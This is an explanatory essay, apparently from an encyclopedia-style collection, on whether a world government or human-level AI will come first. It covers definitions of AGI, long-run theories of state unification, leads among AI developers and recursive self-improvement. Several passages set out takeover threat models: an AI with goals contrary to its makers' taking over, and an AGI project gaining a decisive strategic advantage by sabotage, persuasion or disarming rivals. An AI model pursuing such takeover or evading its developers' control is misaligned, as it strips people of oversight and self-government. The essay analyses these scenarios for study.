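# Will World Government Come Before Human-Level AI? The Case For and Against Global Coordination

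## What counts as a world government and as human-level AI

A world government would be a single political authority over all humankind that could make and enforce binding rules for every state. Philosophers and emperors have proposed one since ancient times. None exists today, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) notes that some theorists see one taking shape in the institutions of global capitalism. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual or economic work that humans do. People dispute whether it already exists, and much of that dispute is about what the term means.

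The order matters because whichever comes first could shape the other. A world government could decide who builds human-level AI, how fast and under what rules. If the AI came first, it could give its first owner enough power to become the world government. A separate, practical question is whether states should coordinate over AI at all, with or without a government above them.

### World government, world authority and singleton

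Theorists differ over how much a world government must control. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used the term for a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have. The legal scholar Richard Falk listed minimum features: compulsory settlement of all disputes by a third party under law, complete disarmament of states and regions, a global legislature with means of enforcement, and some central leadership. Alexander Wendt, a theorist of international relations, requires less. His world state holds a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, but it could keep national armies and needs no single leader whose decisions are final. Its members could keep control of culture, the economy and local politics. A world that met Wendt's definition might therefore fail Falk's simply because states still had armies, so a forecast of "world government"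 is hard to interpret unless the forecaster defines the term.

A world authority is a narrower global body with enforcement powers over one field, such as atomic energy or AI, while states stay sovereign in everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar arrangement proposed by the philosopher Thomas Pogge, in which states have final authority in some areas and central organs with coercive powers have it in others. Iris Marion Young, a critical theorist, proposed seven global regimes, each covering a different subject, including peace and security, trade and finance, and communications and transport. Her 2002 list does not include AI, but an eighth regime could be added for it.

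The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced a more abstract term. A singleton, writes Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include:

1. the ability to prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy;
2. the ability to control the most important matters within its realm, among them taxes and the division of territory.

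A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, but the term also covers orders without an ordinary government. A superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart would qualify. So would a moral code that spreads because its followers give one another preferential treatment, provided it led to coordinated action worldwide. Bostrom also counts a world whose advanced cultures have all converged on the same values. All of these could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, in which each party would gain from joint restraint but none will hold back alone. The concept is broader than world government because it is defined by this ability, whatever form the order takes.

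Some world governments would not be singletons. Bostrom notes that a government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach. A weak world government would not qualify either, because it could hardly prevent threats to its own existence. Rawls feared that a world government might be weak in this way, ruling over a "fragile empire" full of civil strife. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form, but he says that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral".

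### Human-level AI and superintelligence

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that AGI had arrived.

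Huang did not define AGI, as The Next Web observed in *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), and Nvidia had a financial interest in the claim, since it supplied the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. He had already declared AGI's arrival once that year, based on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that he would eat his hat if Astra did not fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant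 marketing term", though he allowed that it was "sort of" here.

The disagreement is partly about facts but more about what counts as a world government or human-level AI, and published criteria differ a great deal.

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) give the most permissive definition in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a *Nature* essay published seven months before Astra. They judge a machine by the kinds of evidence people use to judge one another, arranged in tiers. As Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises them, the tiers run from adequate conversation, through expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, to revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Frontier language models already pass the conversational and expert tiers. Few humans reach the top tier, and on this view AGI need not exceed human capacity.

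OpenAI's charter uses an economic standard: "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that wages, regulation and institutions determine what counts as economically valuable, so the standard changes when they do. OpenAI has also used the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans, or at what.

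Stricter definitions start from human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It splits cognition into ten abilities, worth 10% each, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A model could in principle be very valuable to employers and still miss this standard, and Hendrycks and colleagues say explicitly that they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI.

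ARC Prize, a foundation that runs tests of machine reasoning, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the interface common to all models and 99.9% on one that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. On the second interface, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This is a strong result on learning efficiency, which is central to ARC Prize's definition, but ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI because the test environments, unlike the real world, are closed and deterministic.

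Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply directly to the *Nature* essay in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence in new situations, and that recent claims of success depend on a weakened version of the term. This argument doesn't depend on their evidence that models are brittle, which is more likely to become outdated because it draws largely on studies from 2025 and earlier.

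*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) applies several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under those based on psychometric profile and efficiency of learning, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that AI had replaced labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise settles nothing about Astra, but it does show that the same evidence can yield opposite answers under different definitions.

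The definition of human-level AI can settle which comes first. If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI had arrived by February 2026, when no world government existed, so AI came first. Under a strict definition, the question remains open. Any date for AGI therefore needs to come with the definition used.

Many of the arguments about AI and world government depend on what might follow AGI, such as superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* notes that superintelligence has no agreed threshold either. In November 2026 Elon Musk announced that it had arrived. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of machine learning, answered that cars still cannot drive themselves in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief,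 on AI* (2026).

An intelligence explosion is one route from AGI to superintelligence. Once AI does most AI research, each generation of systems could help build a more capable successor, which would do the research faster still. AI already writes code and runs experiments for its developers, but Outlook India reports that no system has yet developed a successor on its own. If an intelligence explosion happened fast enough within one project, that project might gain a decisive strategic advantage. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research group Forethought, uses that term for a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination.

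### A ladder of coordination

Between the present system of states and a world state lie many intermediate arrangements. They form a rough ladder.

| Rung | What states set up | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Shared norms | Common expectations of conduct, and informal networks of officials | Nothing by force; a state that breaks a norm risks its reputation |
| Treaty | Written obligations, sometimes with agreed penalties | Whatever the other parties are willing to punish |
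| Inspectorate | A standing body with a right to enter sites and see records | Disclosure; states decide what to do about a breach |
| Joint developer | One project that several governments sponsor and oversee | Rules for its own staff and systems; outsiders comply only in return for access |
| World state | A common authority with its own means of coercion | Binding rules on every state |

Some scholars defend norms even though they lack force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the "English school" of international relations holds that states already form a society with authoritative rules and need no ruler. Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, favours networks of regulators, judges and legislators who work with their foreign counterparts "without coercion". Thomas Weiss, who writes on the United Nations, considers such voluntary arrangements plainly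 inadequate for global problems.

Treaties vary more than any other rung. Immanuel Kant's pacific federation of 1795 would secure its members' freedom without acquiring any power like that of a state. In 1713, the Abbé de Saint-Pierre had proposed a much tougher arrangement, a permanent and irrevocable alliance of European princes. A congress would judge their quarrels, and the members would jointly attack any state that defied it. On paper that comes close to a government, but it would still have depended on princes choosing to send their armies. Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought the plan perfectly rational but doubted that the princes would ever agree to it.

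An inspectorate addresses a different weakness, undetected breaches, which can't be punished. Verification means checking that parties keep an agreement, through inspection, tracking computer chips or other means. Inspectors with no further power can only report breaches. If they can also shut down a laboratory, even against its government's wishes, they become a world authority in the sense above.

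The joint developer, here an international AGI project, fits the ladder least well because it exists to build something, while the lower rungs exist mainly to restrain. States could build AI together without inspecting anyone else, or run an inspectorate without a joint project. In a podcast from Forethought, where she is a researcher, Rose Hadshar discusses an "Intelsat model" for such a project, named after the consortium that built a shared network of communications satellites. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than as a weapon or a science project. What the project could enforce depends on what it builds. It could offer or withhold access to an ordinary product, but if its AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, it could do most of what a world state does.

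### Three sequences

If world government comes before AGI, it could, at least in principle, regulate AI through ordinary legislation. A single authority would set the pace and decide who may build AI, with no foreign rival that might pull ahead while it hesitated. It would still have to find secret projects within its own territory. Bostrom adds that a singleton that existed before a breakthrough could share the gains more equitably than one that the winner of a race set up afterwards.

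If AI comes first, companies or rival states build it under whatever rules they have at the time. Forethought lists several possible outcomes. Technical bottlenecks might slow progress and let competitors catch up, so that existing governments can adapt to AI. AI with goals contrary to its makers' might take over. States might respond together, wisely. Or the leading project might become a de facto world government without anyone having planned it, and the rules it wrote for its own board would then serve as something like a world constitution.

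As a middle course, states could create a limited authority over AI before either AGI or a world government exists. They would give up control of one technology but keep their armies, taxes and laws. This bargain makes some sense before AGI arrives, because no state can be sure of winning the race to build it and each has reason to insure itself against losing. However, under a permissive definition AGI already exists, so such an authority could at best precede superintelligence. And if the authority held the world's only superintelligent system, its power would not be limited in practice, so its founders would have to agree in advance on what happens to that power.

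### What will happen and what would be good

Showing that one of these sequences is likely does not show that it is desirable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of world government raise separate objections to its feasibility, its desirability and its necessity, and answering one does not answer the others. Kant considered a world republic the ideal end of history but unattainable in his own day, and he regarded a universal monarchy as a "graveyard of freedom". Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. Falk thinks humane global governance without a world government is both more likely and better, and each claim needs its own reasons. Rousseau raised the further issue of the harm done in getting there. He thought a federation of Europe could come about only through revolution, which might do more harm at a stroke than the federation would prevent for ages.

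The same distinction applies to proposals about AI. Forethought prefers a multilateral project led by governments to a private one if the first AGI project might turn into a world government. This is advice on preparing for a possibility, and Forethought says explicitly that other considerations could outweigh it.

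## The argument that states will merge into one over centuries

The best-known case for a coming world state is Wendt's *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), which argues that rivalry between states with no common ruler will eventually unite them under one. The argument does not involve AI. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), an essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*, called Wendt perhaps America's most influential theorist of international relations. He guesses that a world state will emerge in "100–200(?) years", or roughly 2100 to 2200, and adds that his argument does not depend on the date.

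### Why rivalry would push states together

The argument starts with the destruction war causes. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that people accept a ruler because even the weakest of them can kill the strongest. He did not apply this to states, which are much harder to destroy. Daniel Deudney, a theorist of international relations, argues that a single nuclear missile attack can now destroy a state, so states have the same reason to submit to a common power.

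Deudney treats the new weapons as an outside development that makes unification more probable, whereas Wendt thinks that anarchy itself produces them. (In this literature, "anarchy" means the absence of a supreme authority, not disorder.) With nobody to protect it, each state arms, its neighbours arm in response, and any state that gains a technological lead forces the others to copy it or perish. War therefore tends to become more destructive as long as anarchy lasts.

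He concedes that this pressure is not enough, for two reasons. First, as the philosopher Gregory Kavka pointed out, a nuclear aggressor cannot expect to survive its own war, so states that deter one another may prefer a stand-off to giving up sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Second, a common power might suit every state once it existed, but no state can rely on its protection while the others are still deciding whether to join.

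To fill the gap, Wendt borrows the idea of a "struggle for recognition" from the German philosopher Hegel. Recognising people means accepting that they have a legitimate standing of their own, so that one may not kill or use them at will. Wendt holds that people want recognition about as much as they want safety, and points to their willingness to die in wars and revolutions. Recognition extracted by force does not satisfy the person who gets it. In Hegel's example, a master receives a slave's deference, but it is worth little to him because he has denied that the slave's judgement counts. The slave also resists when he can. Unequal orders can last a long time, but Wendt expects only mutual recognition between equals to be stable in the end.

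Mutual recognition also gives the parties something in common. When European states recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648, each gained rights that it held only as a member of the group, and they were willing to defend the group's rules against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire. Hobbes's argument has no comparable explanation of how selfish states might come to identify with one another.

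### From a system of states to a world state

Wendt describes five stages. Each of the first four solves one problem and leaves another.

1. **A system of states.** No state recognises any other, and each may conquer the rest. Strong states absorb weak ones, while equals wear each other out until they agree to mutual recognition.
2. **A society of states.** States accept one another's sovereignty but still fight limited wars. These wars become costlier, and the people who have to die in them press their leaders to stop.
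3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully. However, if a revolution somewhere produces an aggressor, nobody has a duty to help its victims.
4. **Collective security.** Members defend one another on the principle of "all for one, one for all". Since they remain sovereign, any of them can still leave and rearm.
5. **The world state.** States hand over the right to use organised violence to a common authority, which enforces the recognition of states and individuals alike.

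The stages follow a logical order rather than a strictly historical one, so the world could skip stages or slide back. He argues that if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the 1940s, the conquered peoples would either have revolted and restored anarchy or have won recognition from their rulers, which would have made the empire a true world state.

The last step is the hardest to explain, because great powers have the most to lose from it. Wendt answers that recognition is only charity if it depends on a great power's goodwill, so small states and individuals will keep demanding an enforceable right to it. As destructive weapons spread, these states and individuals will be able to threaten the great powers (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda), and smaller states may federate into new great powers. He thinks a rational great power would then choose binding law over growing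 threats. But great powers can also try to keep dangerous weapons out of weaker hands, or deter whoever gets them. Wendt's argument gives them a reason to share authority but doesn't show that they will.

He also answers Kant's fear that a world state would be despotic. A despotic world state would deny its subjects equal recognition, so they would keep struggling for it and the regime would be unstable. He also regards the current system as a kind of despotism, because sovereign states can kill foreigners without having to account to them. The first reply applies only to the long run, since a world despotism could be unstable in his sense and still last for generations.

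### Can an outcome be inevitable?

Wendt's argument is teleological, meaning that it explains a process by the end towards which it moves. Most social scientists reject such explanations, and he defends them at length. His model is the growth of an embryo. Similarly, a puppy will become a dog unless disease or death intervenes, even though it does not try to. A system's built-in constraints eliminate unstable arrangements until it reaches one that sustains itself, which theorists of self-organisation call an attractor. This explanation does not require the future to cause the present.

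Even if this method is sound, it does not establish which end-state to expect. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist, held that states under anarchy balance against one another and so preserve anarchy. Wendt notes that anarchy is an attractor too. Whether to expect anarchy or a world state depends on whether armed sovereign states can remain at peace, and nuclear deterrence is a reason to think they can.

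"Inevitable" also carries a qualification. In a footnote, Wendt lists an asteroid impact, plague and ecological collapse as shocks that could stop the process.

The theory is difficult to test. Biologists know how embryos develop because they have watched many of them, but there is only one world system, and it has not finished developing. Wendt suggests looking at the long-run consolidation of political units, the histories of existing states and computer simulations, and admits that none of these would be decisive. A more serious problem is that opposite observations can fit the theory. Mergers of states support it, but Wendt argues that the nationalism that broke up the colonial empires does too, because peoples must win recognition separately before they can freely join something larger. Since he also allows for setbacks and sets no deadline, it is hard to say what evidence would count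 against his theory.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, attacked the argument from within Wendt's own school. Constructivists believe that the identities and interests of states come from shared ideas and practices, which people can change. On that view a world state is possible, but people might also refuse it, so Shannon objected to Wendt's claim that it is inevitable. Wendt had anticipated this objection in 2003, arguing that people can affect how and how quickly a world state forms, but not whether it does. This reply succeeds only if every other outcome is unstable, which is the point in dispute.

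### Extrapolating from the number of states

Another argument relies on a count of independent political units rather than on philosophy. In the 2005 lecture *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, the anthropologist Carneiro estimated that there were about half a million of them around 1500 BC, most of them single villages. By 2005 there were 193. He called the trend almost irresistible and said it would clearly end in the political unification of the world.

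Carneiro's explanation is conquest in places the losers cannot escape. He had lived among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, whose farming yielded more per unit of land or labour than that of the Inca. Yet the Kuikuru lived in one independent village of about 145 people, while the Inca had an empire of some ten million, so surplus food alone could not explain the difference. Both regions had wars, but in Amazonia a defeated village could move and clear another patch of forest. On the coast of Peru, villages lay in narrow valleys enclosed by desert, mountains and sea. Once the valleys filled up, the losers had to stay and submit. Villages became chiefdoms, and the stronger chiefdoms conquered the weaker until kingdoms ruled whole valleys.

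In an interview printed with the lecture, Carneiro said that a world state, if it happens, would take "hundreds of years, maybe thousands". Chase-Dunn and Inoue (2010), in *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy*, report that he had earlier given a specific date. In 2004, they write, he projected that the number of political units would fall from 600,000 in 1500 BC to one in 2300.

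For the number of political units to reach one by 2300, it would have to fall nearly eight times as fast as it has so far. It fell from 600,000 to 193 over some 3,500 years, halving about every 300 years on average. At that rate, it would not reach one until around 4300.

A raw count also gives Monaco and China equal weight. *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* (Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024) instead uses the "effective number", a measure that political scientists usually apply to parties. It is calculated by squaring each state's share of the world's area or population, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. If one state held 90% of the world's land and ten others held 1% each, the effective number would be about 1.2 rather than 11. This number has fallen exponentially for 5,000 years. A companion chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger* (Taagepera and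 Nemčok, 2024), extrapolates the growth of the largest empire's area instead.

| Forecast | Basis | Single world state by |
|---|---|---|
| Wendt | Personal guess | 2100–2200 |
| Carneiro, as reported by Chase-Dunn and Inoue | Number of independent units | 2300 |
| Louis Marano (1973), as reported by Chase-Dunn and Inoue | Long-run growth of polities | 3500 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states, by area | 3700 |
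| Taagepera and Nemčok | Area of the largest state | 4400 |
| Taagepera and Nemčok | Effective number of states, by population | 5000 |

The extrapolations differ by 2,700 years, though they all extend the same broad trend. The starting figures are also uncertain. *More People and Yet Fewer States*, the opening chapter of the book by Taagepera and Nemčok, describes the number of tribes and states falling from tens of thousands over 5,000 years, while Carneiro estimates hundreds of thousands at a later date. Both accounts show the number falling, but the projected dates deserve little weight.

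### Conquest in a nuclear age, and the new states since 1945

The long decline was uneven. Chase-Dunn and Inoue, sociologists at the University of California, Riverside, distinguish ordinary cycles, in which large states rise and fall back, from "upward sweeps", in which a state grows larger than any before it in the same region. Their research group has identified 24 sweeps in five world regions since the early Bronze Age, or about one per region every thousand years. These sweeps account for the long-run trend. Typically, a sweep happens when a state on the edge of a rich region conquers it for its surplus.

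Modern Europe broke this pattern. Napoleonic France and twentieth-century Germany both tried to conquer the other leading states, and coalitions led by capitalist powers defeated them. The Dutch, the British and then the Americans led the system without absorbing their main rivals. Each leader was larger relative to the system than the one before, but Chase-Dunn and Inoue judged in 2010 that this trend could not continue, because no existing state was large enough to replace the United States.

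Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle. Carneiro's mechanism depends on the victor absorbing the loser, but a nuclear-armed state facing defeat could destroy the victor too. Conquest might still remove some weaker states, but mergers among the nuclear powers would almost certainly have to be voluntary, and Carneiro said in his interview that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. If he was right, the trend he described should stop well before only one state remains.

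The number of states has risen since 1945. The United Nations had 51 founding members and now has 193. This exaggerates the growth, because defeated and neutral countries did not join at first, but most of the increase came from the break-up of colonial empires. Montenegro and South Sudan have become independent since Carneiro gave his lecture.

*Cycles of Rise and Fall, Upsweeps and Collapses*, a paper from the research programme on upward sweeps, argues that decolonisation has only masked the trend, which continues in the growing size of the leading powers and the rise of international organisations. Eighty years is short compared with 3,500. But the reversal may be more than temporary, because it coincided with nuclear deterrence and with wide acceptance that peoples have a right to govern themselves, both of which make conquest harder.

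Graber (2015) considers two readings of the twentieth century. In one, political integration has stalled and will resume by force. In the other, it now happens by consent, with states giving up some autonomy to the League of Nations and then the United Nations because they feared another global war. In support of the second reading, he finds that population density statistically accounts for about 75% of the variation in voluntary federation. But he has only eleven data points, one per decade, and two quantities that both trend over a century will often correlate without any causal link.

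Joining the United Nations also falls far short of merging. Chase-Dunn and Inoue point out that its members can legitimately make war and remain members, while the provinces of a federal state may not fight one another. As a better test, they propose comparing the combined budgets of the United Nations, the World Bank and similar bodies with the world economy and with the revenues of national governments. This comparison could reveal a growing central authority even while the number of states rose.

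Peter Turchin and Sergey Gavrilets raise a different problem in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*. As Chase-Dunn and Inoue summarise their view, societies stay cooperative because less cooperative ones lose to more cooperative rivals. A world state would have no rivals, so free riders would spread and its cohesion would decay. Chase-Dunn and Inoue reply that this neglects internal causes of state formation, such as population pressure, class conflict and fiscal crisis, and that institutions can change how states compete. Their reply helps to explain how a world state could form more than how it would hold together, although Wendt argues that a world state could prevent secession and that citizens with secure recognition would have little reason to secede.

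Chase-Dunn and Inoue want to speed up the trend, and set out a programme to bring about significant democratic integration within three decades, or by about 2040. This is a political goal rather than a forecast, and they concede that the forces for a global state seemed relatively weak.

### A world system of governance

*The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025), a working paper from Sweden's Institute for Futures Studies, defines a "world system of governance" as a set of global political institutions that would significantly reduce the risk of war between states, have legitimate authority to resolve their conflicts, and make cooperation much easier. This definition does not require a world state. A voluntary union of sovereign states could meet it, as could a central government with a monopoly on force.

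They argue that three major schools of international relations all give reasons to expect such a system. Some realists expect nuclear weapons to force states into common institutions. Constructivists can point to Wendt's argument from recognition. Liberals expect trade to make war too expensive, institutions to build trust, and democracies to avoid fighting one another.

The three schools agree only because the definition is broad enough to include all their endpoints. Deudney, their main realist, rejects a world state that centralises force, and wants several separate authorities to share control over the most destructive weapons. The liberals would stop at something like a global European Union. Wendt regards any arrangement without a monopoly of force as transitional, because a great power could still use violence without answering for it.

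Jebari and Adler expect the system to emerge "over the course of one or two centuries", but say "a few centuries" when they discuss timing in detail. They found no date in the literature other than Wendt's. Their estimate rests on the recent growth of global institutions and on trade, which rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022. Fifty years of growth is a weak basis for forecasting a century or more ahead. Globalisation has come in waves, as Chase-Dunn and Inoue emphasise, and the great wave of the nineteenth century did not prevent the First World War.

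John Mearsheimer, a prominent realist, offers two objections. He argues that international institutions are tools of powerful states, so other states will not peacefully submit to them, and that oceans prevent any one power from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer the argument about oceans by pointing to nuclear-powered fleets, long-range drones, space-based systems and cyber warfare. They don't answer the argument about institutions beyond noting that liberals dispute it, though it is more damaging to a forecast that relies on institutions growing peacefully.

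Jebari and Adler are mainly interested in human extinction. According to the "time of perils" hypothesis, the risk of extinction is much higher now than in the past, but will fall permanently to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century. If the risk stayed at that level every century, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years would be 84%. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance could bring the risk down. It would make war between great powers less likely and ease the rivalry that leads them to run dangerous weapons programmes carelessly. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, accidentally released anthrax spores in 1979.

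The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that unification would help enough. A world government would have reason to protect all of humanity, but the United States already contains over 4% of it, so the incentive would grow only about twentyfold. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit would come mainly from ending competition between states, not from leaders caring about more people. That is a good answer for dangers created by rivalry, which they say include an AI arms race. But unification helps only if it happens before the danger arrives, and they accept that the longer it takes, the more risk humanity will face in the meantime.

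## The argument that AI comes first and creates the world government

A world state that takes centuries to form would come too late to govern the first human-level AI. Some theorists expect AI to arrive first and give its owner the power to govern everyone. Bostrom described this route in 2005 as one way his singleton hypothesis could come true. The hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton.

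Part of his case is the same extrapolation Carneiro made from the growth of political units. He also expects support for a singleton to grow if arms races and other global coordination problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI might also help by making a singleton easier to run, though wider use of cryptography would make centralised control harder. He allows that "enlightened resistance" could make a singleton less likely if its costs and risks outweighed the benefits.

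His remaining reason is a technological breakthrough. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could stop anyone else from catching up. This route requires neither a long historical trend nor the consent of other states. Even nuclear weapons might not prevent conquest if the leader found a way to disable its rivals' weapons before they could fire them.

A singleton formed this way might also last. Wendt expects a despotic world state to be unstable, but Bostrom thinks that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies could make a singleton perpetually stable by preventing any internal challenge.

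The hypothesis doesn't specify when a singleton will form or what kind it will be, so someone could accept it and still doubt that AI will produce one soon.

### From the first AGI project to a world government

The philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar worked out the breakthrough route for AGI in a January 2026 note for Forethought. They begin by asking who gives the AI its instructions. A developer has to set out how its AI should behave in a document, often called a constitution or model specification. The document will be unclear in some cases, and someone must have the power to change it. The most obvious choice is the project's governing board, which would then have the final say over what the AI and the project's later systems do.

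This assumes that developers can solve alignment, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If they can't, the board's authority will give it little control over the AI, and the AI itself might take over.

The next step is an intelligence explosion, which would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest that the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build its own army and disarm every other military power without bloodshed. It might also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop others from developing superintelligence. Unless someone quickly restrained it, the project would have a decisive strategic advantage.

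At that point the project would determine what happened to the rest of the world. It could give the power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but only if it chose to. This is why MacAskill and Hadshar call it a de facto world government. It would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but it might not be a world state in Wendt's, because his definition requires a monopoly on *legitimate* force and people outside the project would have had no say in creating it.

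The likelihood of this outcome depends on what they call the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is the rate at which capabilities improve. Scale depends largely on how long rapid progress continues, since a longer period of it will produce a more capable superintelligence. Concentration is how much of the explosion can happen inside the project, without help from third parties. If the explosion were fast but stalled after a few weeks, the leader might end up only modestly ahead. If the project depended on outside suppliers, they could slow it down or stop it.

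MacAskill and Hadshar say that nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated an intelligence explosion would be, and that the evidence cannot rule out one that is highly fast, sustained and concentrated. That is a good reason to prepare for such an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is probable. They also call an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" without arguing for it in the note.

They think a private company is the AI developer least likely to become a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force once it looks too powerful. A government project has no higher authority over it, although rival states could threaten it. A consortium of governments would be even harder to stop, because it would have fewer rivals and could include the whole semiconductor supply chain.

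The argument about companies depends on officials noticing in time. An intelligence explosion fast enough to give a company a decisive strategic advantage might also be too fast for its government to follow. If the government did step in, it would be running the leading project itself, so intervening might only change who ends up in control.

MacAskill and Hadshar call the note work in progress, from a line of research they had no plans to pursue at the time. They also say their list of what a superintelligent project could do is speculative.

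### How far ahead the leading developers are

Leads in AI were short in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models led it, for a median of about seven weeks, and none stayed on top for 100 days.

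These numbers somewhat overstate the turnover. Epoch counts models rather than companies, so a developer that overtakes its own model starts a new lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for 98, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row. Epoch also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error.

Open-weight models give a better idea of how far behind the rest of the world is. Anyone with enough computing power can run these models, because their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points.

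The lag in months is less certain than it looks. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points would take nearly seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

The American lead over China has been longer than most leads that one company has held over another. According to Epoch AI, American developers have made every model at the frontier since 2023, while Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. If the US government took over its leading developers, this gap would matter more than how often the lead changes among them.

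All these comparisons use release dates. A company could keep its best system for its own research, and its real lead would then be longer than the index shows. It would have a strong reason to do this during an intelligence explosion.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If progress continued at this pace, other developers would probably catch up before any project could dominate the world, so the argument depends on progress accelerating. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) sets out a test for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing.

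Their model is a loop. Research effort produces more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI adds to research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, which is the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Acceleration sustains itself if the three elasticities multiply to more than 1:

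*return to research × effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1*

Below 1, growth slows down unless people keep adding researchers or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They use 6.5 for the effect of algorithms on capability, based on data on how ECI scores rise with training compute. The effect of capability on research effort must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

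Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that even fourfold is very likely an overestimate, which would put the true figure further below the threshold.

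This suggests that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, but the calculation is rough. The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably risen in that time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger and that self-sustaining acceleration is still possible in the near future.

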